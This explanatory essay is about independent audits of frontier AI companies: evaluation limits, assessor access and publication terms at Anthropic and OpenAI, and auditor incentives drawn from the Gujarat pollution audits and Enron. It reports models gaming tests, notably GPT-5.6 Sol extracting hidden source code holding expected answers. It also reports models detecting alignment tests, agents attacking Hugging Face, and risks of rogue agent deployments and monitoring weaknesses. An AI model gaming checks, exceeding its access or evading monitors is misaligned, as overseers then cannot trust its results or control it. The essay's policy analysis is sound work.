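There is some evidence that models notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where it understood that high scores might block its release or lead the company to remove some of its knowledge. It still answered correctly, so it showed little sign of underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected its alignment was being tested, and it found none in the versions used for comparison. A model that notices a test isn't necessarily cheating in it, but the auditor is left unsure what a good result means.

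A dishonest company could produce the same effect by applying stricter filters to the auditor's account. An auditor can guard against this by sending some requests through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company can't tell which requests are the auditor's. A model may still detect a test from its wording, so the auditor should also use real requests from past users and, where possible, read the model's reasoning.

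After 3,000 clean results, a careful auditor would write something like: "In March, we sent 3,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from an independently checked sample of past use, to the version then available to the public. The safeguards stopped all of them. The result supports the company's claim for ordinary users of that version. It does not cover skilled attackers, whom we tested separately." The company would probably prefer "Auditors confirmed that our safeguards stop 99.9% of harmful requests," which omits the date, the version tested and the exclusion of skilled attackers.

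### How much evaluations can tell an auditor

The same difficulties affect tests of what a model can do. Just as an auditor testing safeguards may miss a clever attack, an auditor testing capabilities may underestimate a model that could do much better with more help or more time.

In one set of simulated cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor who stopped at 10 million would have reported much weaker hacking ability. OpenAI accepts that such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound can show that a model is above a fixed threshold in a safety framework, but it can't show that the model is below it, which is what the developer needs to know.

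Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific test setting. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they think nobody is watching.

Evaluations are still useful. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models complete tasks in ways people don't want, they aren't doing so to pursue a long-term goal of their own. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. The tests work better for finding danger than for ruling it out. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, the auditor knows that it can, despite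 any doubts about the sample. A failure to break in is weaker evidence because it has many possible explanations.

Auditors should therefore require more evidence for a good opinion than for a bad one. A good opinion should also expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each one state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when those conditions change.

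### Who counts as qualified?

OpenAI promised "qualified" auditors in 2023 but did not explain what would qualify them, and the industry had no settled meaning for the word. Eleven days before OpenAI published its framework, Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported the launch of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification. Semafor counted only a handful of reputable AI auditing firms.

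By September 2026 there were a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI companies. But few people can do all the work an audit requires. Checking the claim about harmful requests takes somebody who understands sampling, somebody good at breaking safeguards, an expert who can tell whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous, and somebody who can read release records and interview managers.

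No single person will have all these skills. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. They also propose accrediting auditors, with a basic qualification and extra ones for fields such as biosecurity. This would keep out people who know nothing about AI, but an auditor can pass an exam on method and still be poor at finding hidden faults.

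A practical test would be better. In an experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, teams tried to identify a model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. The experiment was about access, but the same set-up could test competence. An accrediting body could give candidates equal access to a model with several planted faults and see how many they find. It could also ask two teams to audit the same company separately. If they reached different conclusions from the same evidence, at least one of them would probably be wrong.

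Experienced auditors may be less independent. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before he turned to AI, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers. Requiring auditors to have no ties at all to the companies could leave only people who don't know where to look for problems.

### Can anyone audit without settled standards?

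An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules that took decades to develop, but frontier AI has no comparable rules. Brundage and colleagues concede that no widely accepted criteria are detailed enough, and that existing laws contain few substantive standards to audit against.

Existing standards don't cover the hard parts of an audit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published its advice to outside evaluators in July 2026. The advice covers automated tests of what models can do, but not tests of safeguards, of agents that use tools, or of how models are inclined to behave. An auditor would find little in it about the 1-in-1,000 claim or about agents that escape from a test environment.

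AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators' working conditions, such as their independence and access. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that the standard doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator can fully comply with AEF-1 and still have no agreed way to decide whether a company is safe enough.

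Sceptics conclude that audits are premature and may do harm. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl argues against a market of licensed AI auditors. Scholl recalls that before the 2008 crash, government-approved credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to packages of loans that turned out to be far riskier. The agencies had commercial reasons to be generous, but the ratings did so much damage because others relied on them. A bad AI audit could similarly lead a hospital or a ministry to trust a model it would otherwise have treated with caution.

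One answer is to audit companies against their own promises. A promise such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000" is a good criterion once the parties have defined the terms, and no standards body has to approve it. This method works well only for specific promises. If a company promises only that it "may consider" pausing, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it had kept its word, whatever it did. The method also rewards companies for promising less, unless auditors say plainly when a promise is too vague to check.

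A more ambitious answer is to fix the goals and let the methods develop. Brundage and colleagues favour this because a detailed standard may be out of date within months, and companies will aim for whatever it measures. If a standard specified 3,000 requests from a published list, developers would soon have safeguards that stopped everything on the list. But loose standards let a company look for the auditor whose interpretation suits it best. An oversight body, which would first have to be set up, could limit this by inspecting auditors' work and withdrawing accreditation from careless ones.

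According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in favour of standards for their profession.

In the meantime, auditors can usefully check narrow claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, whether the released model is the one it tested, and whether somebody with authority saw the results before the launch. These are questions of fact, and an auditor with access to the records can often answer them with more certainty than questions about what a model might do. There are no agreed standards yet for judging whether a company is safe, so an auditor asked that question today should not answer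 with a simple yes.

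## What outside assessors may see and publish

An auditor needs the release records, which only the developer can provide, to find out whether anybody with authority saw the test results before a launch. The auditor then needs permission to publish the answer. A developer can be generous with access and strict about publication, or the reverse. In autumn 2026, Anthropic showed METR's evaluators a great deal of internal data, then removed most of the best evidence from METR's public report.

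### Testing a model from outside the company

For outside testing, developers used to give a few specialists access to a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported tests of early versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things.

METR had fairly open access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. An external interface let it use both the finished model and a version without guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI updated its answers to a METR questionnaire and described some incidents from its own use of the model.

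GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR still reached its main conclusion, that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was checking.

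OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR says both sides understood that this review was about confidentiality, and that the review did not lead METR to change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

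METR also said that this kind of test may soon stop working. It was reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour. If the next model behaves better, it may have become more honest or just better at avoiding detection, and METR would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out which.

Assessors can answer similar questions by looking at training data. John Steidley of Palisade Research, cited in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, gives the example of a model that does well in a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone who can see the training data can tell whether the developer trained the model to pass that test.

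### Four developers in one report

METR tried assessing companies instead of single models in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very resistant to the companies' countermeasures.

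METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could use. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, for information only.

However, until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without the public finding out. This matters even if no company left. A company with an alarming private report has more reason to leave than one with a reassuring report, so the companies that remain may look better than the industry as a whole.

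METR admitted that it had held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR depends on good relations with developers, and its *Featured Research* lists at least six partnerships with them between October 2025 and August 2026. METR deserves credit for being open about this, but its report doesn't show which of the four developers is the most careless.

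METR has criticised a developer in public despite these good relations. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's writing on the risks of automated AI research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

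Anthropic's argument also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR had seen some of this evidence during other projects but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. In an earlier review, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic report and commented on what the company removed. Assessors should routinely review redactions this way, because readers can't judge whether a deletion was justified.

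### Six days at OpenAI's offices

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the incident at OpenAI. The company first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

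The three investigators had far more material than they could read. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. An auditor in this position can check a random sample of the agents' findings by hand and report how many were wrong, so readers know how far to trust the rest.

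The investigation was weak as an audit because it was too short and the parties had agreed on questions but not on criteria. According to its title, METR's report is about the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Someone can explain all of that without judging whether OpenAI's managers had taken reasonable precautions.

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. In three weeks, they found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations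 had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers were not free to reveal on their own whether it had. This condition does a lot of harm for very little benefit, because readers can't tell whether the summary is complete, and a hacker or rival would learn almost nothing from a note saying "OpenAI removed a paragraph here".

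### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, and said evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments.

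On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that their access is roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The researchers may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

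Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is probably the most useful clause in the agreement, because a company that redacts too much has to expect the assessor to object publicly.

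Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison overstates the assessors' independence, because banks cannot choose their examiners. The earlier negotiations were less harmonious than the announcement suggested. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

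Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator, and METR is the only one at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its terms don't meet Anthropic's own standard, which includes freedom to publish as one of four conditions for outside evaluation of frontier models. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's terms after the review.

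### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's first major findings from this period of closer access came from a separate project on the speed of Anthropic's research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

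METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, also with a lot of uncertainty.

The access gave METR more than one kind of evidence, and METR gave some kinds more weight than others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that in informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's speed.

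Including unreleased models made a large difference. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, based on its own benchmark index, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when it included newer models that the public could not use. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could claim that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. An assessor without access to the unreleased models could have made that mistake in good faith.

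But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR said the company had deleted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the deletions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

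McCandlish's argument is reasonable, because a report that warns about the speed of AI research shouldn't teach other companies to speed up. Still, the deletions were a loss. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that they prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates and that METR's researchers disagreed about some of the evidence, a disagreement outsiders can't settle.

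METR's report still gave outsiders a reason to ask whether Anthropic's own rules now required it to act. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's safety framework and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as thezvi recounts. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### OpenAI's four agreements

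On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to |
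| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its own tests miss? | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | One training run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's tests of model alignment? | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents | No publication of results about internal-only models |
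| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

**Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will find that last condition hard to enforce, since only OpenAI knows why it withheld something.

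Employees who are not on the list can approach Apollo, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who believes a manager suppressed a warning would therefore have to identify herself to the company before she could explain the problem, and many people in her position would stay silent.

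Apollo can publish information it learns in conversation only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

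Attestation helps keep an assessor from publishing an engineer's misunderstanding or office gossip as fact. It works well when there are logs to check, but badly for evidence that exists only in people's memories, such as accounts of pressure from a boss. Under these terms, Apollo could not have published the complaints about GPT-4o's rushed tests on the employees' word alone.

**METR** can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and may look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour that METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as its example. The agents in that attack were taking an internal test, so someone who studied only the largest training run might well have missed them. A second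 METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

**Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has the clearest terms. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks at the company from early December. They can ask for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can also say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected those conclusions.

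Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though it can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete report, including everything OpenAI removes from the public version. This means Transluce's findings will reach people who can overrule the chief executive, which the 2023 framework did not promise any auditor.

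**Goodfire** develops tools for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. It will monitor training runs, help find the causes of unwanted behaviour and publish some of what it learns. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. Goodfire has no stated claim to check or criteria to check it against, so its work is research assistance rather than an audit.

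### "Employee-like access"

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. He was matching Anthropic's pledge, after the Hugging Face attack alarmed the public.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that all four assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed to have any real right to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. In her view, someone who may discuss company matters only with pre-approved colleagues is hardly an "employee".

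Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, also listed source code, training data and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible. This is much more access than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. But an assessor who has to negotiate each contact can't easily ask staff an unplanned question, as an employee can.

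"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, since most employees can't see everything either. METR suggested a sensible interpretation in October when, according to Mother Jones, it said evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". An OpenAI researcher who studies misaligned behaviour is presumably not confined to a single training run, so METR's own assessment falls short of this standard.

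OpenAI replied to the critics that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time, and says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The reply is accurate but incomplete. Starting with short pilots makes sense when nobody has much experience, but the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, or less than Anthropic had given METR a month earlier.

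OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which may well be true. thezvi considers the four projects worthwhile but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's broader pledge. Perhaps more importantly, thezvi also observes that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo may discover that a model tried to deceive its developers, but no assessor is assigned to check whether an urgent warning about it would reach the board.

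### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during a safety collaboration with outsiders. thezvi leaves open whether this justified the dismissals.

The three researchers' public criticism is about access. Mikita Balesni, one of them, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to what they could see. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, since Altman had already made a public promise, and nobody had a good answer. All three see the November terms as a retreat from that promise and argue that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

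The two accounts could both be true. An employee may be right that outsiders deserve more information and still break a reasonable rule by giving it to them. Judging the dismissals fairly requires knowing what the three shared, with whom, and with what permission. Neither the accusation nor Balesni's account of the negotiations includes those details.

OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside assessors, so even those on Apollo's approved list may become cautious about what they reveal in the new assessments. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling employees in writing what they can share and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues offers some of this reassurance, though it would not help someone who accidentally shares information from a forbidden category.

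### Does limited access defeat an audit?

All auditors work from samples, so limited access does not necessarily ruin an audit. The result depends on who chooses the sample. Suppose a developer has 200 incident reports about its internal AI agents, and 10 describe something serious. An assessor who reads 40 reports chosen at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If the developer chooses the 40, the chance may be zero, however carefully the assessor reads them.

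To calculate how much confidence is lost by reading only 40 reports, the assessor must either have a random sample or know how the developer chose the reports.

Under OpenAI's agreements, METR has to study the largest reinforcement learning run, which at least prevents OpenAI from offering its best-behaved run instead. Apollo's list of OpenAI staff is more worrying, because OpenAI could leave out people who disagree with their managers. This might be unintentional, since a manager who has to name helpful colleagues will probably think first of those who like the project. It would be better to let Apollo draw names at random from everyone who worked on the models. OpenAI could still exclude people for security reasons, and Apollo could publish the number excluded.

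A limit also does less harm if the assessor narrows its conclusion to match. Apollo will examine the claim, among others, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but only for agreed models and periods. If it finds nothing, it can say that it found no attempts by those models in those periods. OpenAI would be wrong to cite that result as evidence about its other models.

As with tests of a model, limited access undermines clean results much more than findings of fault. METR and Redwood worked under escort for three weeks, and the weaknesses they found in OpenAI's monitoring were real regardless of what they did not see.

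Hidden limits are the worst kind, because readers can't allow for a restriction they don't know about. If a company can withdraw from a project without saying so, or forbid assessors to mention redactions, a report may be reassuring because of what it leaves out. Transluce's right to publish OpenAI's refusals largely solves this problem. It also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, since it can expect questions each time it does.

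### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. According to The Straits Times, they worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and a researcher who visits both companies will still know at the second what she learned at the first. Each extra person with access to a model or a list of security flaws is also another target for spies.

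But these are mostly reasons to restrict what assessors take away or publish, and much weaker reasons to restrict what they see. If rivals could have copied Anthropic's methods from METR's report, Anthropic was right to remove the passages describing them, but it did not have to hide the methods from METR. Vetted researchers who work on site with company devices can examine a great deal without taking a copy away.

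Escorting assessors may prevent theft, but employees are unlikely to criticise their managers freely in front of a company escort. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A company could escort assessors near its computers but let them interview staff in private, since a malicious assessor can copy far less from a conversation than from a server.

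The exclusion of model architecture from METR's access at Anthropic is harder to judge. A model's design may be among the company's most valuable secrets, and an assessor can study behaviour and safeguards without knowing it. However, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, monitoring would become harder, and an assessor ought to know. Anthropic could disclose this without revealing the whole design.

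OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models seems too broad. METR reported on Anthropic's unreleased models under code names such as "Model 2" and "Model 3", so assessors can publish findings about such models without revealing everything about them. Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published the results from unreleased models that raised its estimate to 1.9. The Safety and Security Committee will see what Transluce finds, which is an important protection. But if the directors do nothing about a dangerous internal model, Transluce cannot inform the public by publishing its results.

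OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. OpenAI also intends to show Transluce how it uses test results in deciding whether to release a model.

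## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. A frontier AI developer has additional power over its auditors because it decides who may examine its next model. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client and the chance to do similar work again.

How tempting leniency is depends on four quantities. Suppose a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by *d*, and the client's future business is worth *V* to the auditor. If the auditor writes a falsely good report instead, somebody finds out with probability *q*, and the auditor then suffers a penalty *P*, such as a fine or the loss of other clients. An auditor who cared only about money would be lenient whenever

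*d* × *V* > *q* × *P*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the client's future business is worth $3 million and a bad report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. An honest bad report then costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If the penalty for a false report is $10 million but the chance of detection is only 2%, a falsely favorable report costs $200,000 on average. Honesty would cost the auditor less only if the chance of detection exceeded 15%.

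Most auditors presumably care about more than money, but one who hopes to work with a developer again may interpret an ambiguous result in the developer's favour without intending to be dishonest.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from audits of factory pollution in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

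Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

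Regulators, auditors and plant owners nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably making up the numbers.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest in the old one.

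| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average | 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

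To check audits under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had stayed in it. There, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

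Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's behavior under each system and still found more truthful reports under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. In Gujarat, at least, auditors' impartiality improved a great deal when the incentives changed, although earlier research had suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

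About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants in the new system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for readings far above the limit.

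The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can still bribe a better-paid auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work, even with some checks. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work has to cut corners, whoever appoints it.

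The failure of Gujarat's old system may be as instructive for AI as the success of the new one. Certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence are common proposals for AI auditing. The old system had all three, yet nearly a third of its audits contained a false pass.

Gujarat's success will be harder to copy in AI. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it with the same equipment ten days later. There is no such limit for an AI auditor's judgement that safeguards are good enough. Narrower findings are easier to repeat, such as whether the company released the same model it tested. The colleges in Gujarat had no reason to compete with the auditors they checked, because the colleges' own certificates covered a different class of plant. A government institute could play a similar role in AI by repeating a random fifth of an auditor's checks.

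### Enron's accountants and the rating agencies

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s after a huge fraud. Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of the fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). An auditor that also consults for its client risks losing its consulting fees as well as its audit fee if it reports a problem.

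Anthropic has set up a similar conflict. In September 2026, it announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Accenture already worked with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, NPR reported, and neither company's press release acknowledged the possible conflict. If Accenture's evaluators find something that would frighten business customers, the finding will damage a product that their colleagues promote, though this doesn't show that the evaluators will be lenient.

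After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audited and put the profession under a new oversight body. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, testified in favour of compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

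Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. Scholl recalls that if an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank would take it to a more compliant competitor. Agencies lost business immediately if they were strict, while any punishment for leniency was years away and too small to threaten them.

Research that Duflo and colleagues cite supports this account. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to payment in advance. An agency could then no longer lose its fee for a bad rating, though it could still lose the next contract.

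AI evaluation differs from financial auditing in several ways, some of them reassuring. The best-known AI evaluators are non-profits that charge developers little or nothing, and many of their staff chose the work because they worry about AI, whereas accountants don't typically choose their profession out of that kind of concern.

Other differences make the problem worse:

- Large companies generally have to publish audited accounts, so a bank or manufacturer that dislikes its auditor has to find another. In most places, an AI developer can simply go without.
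- A big accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses one loses a large part of its field.
- Investors want honest accounts because they will lose money if the figures are false. Scholl argues that some buyers of AI might prefer a lax verifier, since they want useful features and much of the danger falls on other people.
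- False accounts tend to come out when the money runs out. A lenient AI audit may go undiscovered for much longer, because a dangerous model can go for years without causing a disaster.

Even in accounting, auditors are not reliably punished for their failures. Andersen's clients left it after Enron, but Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

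### Where AI evaluators get their money

Donations pay for most of METR's work, and it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Its donors include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction.

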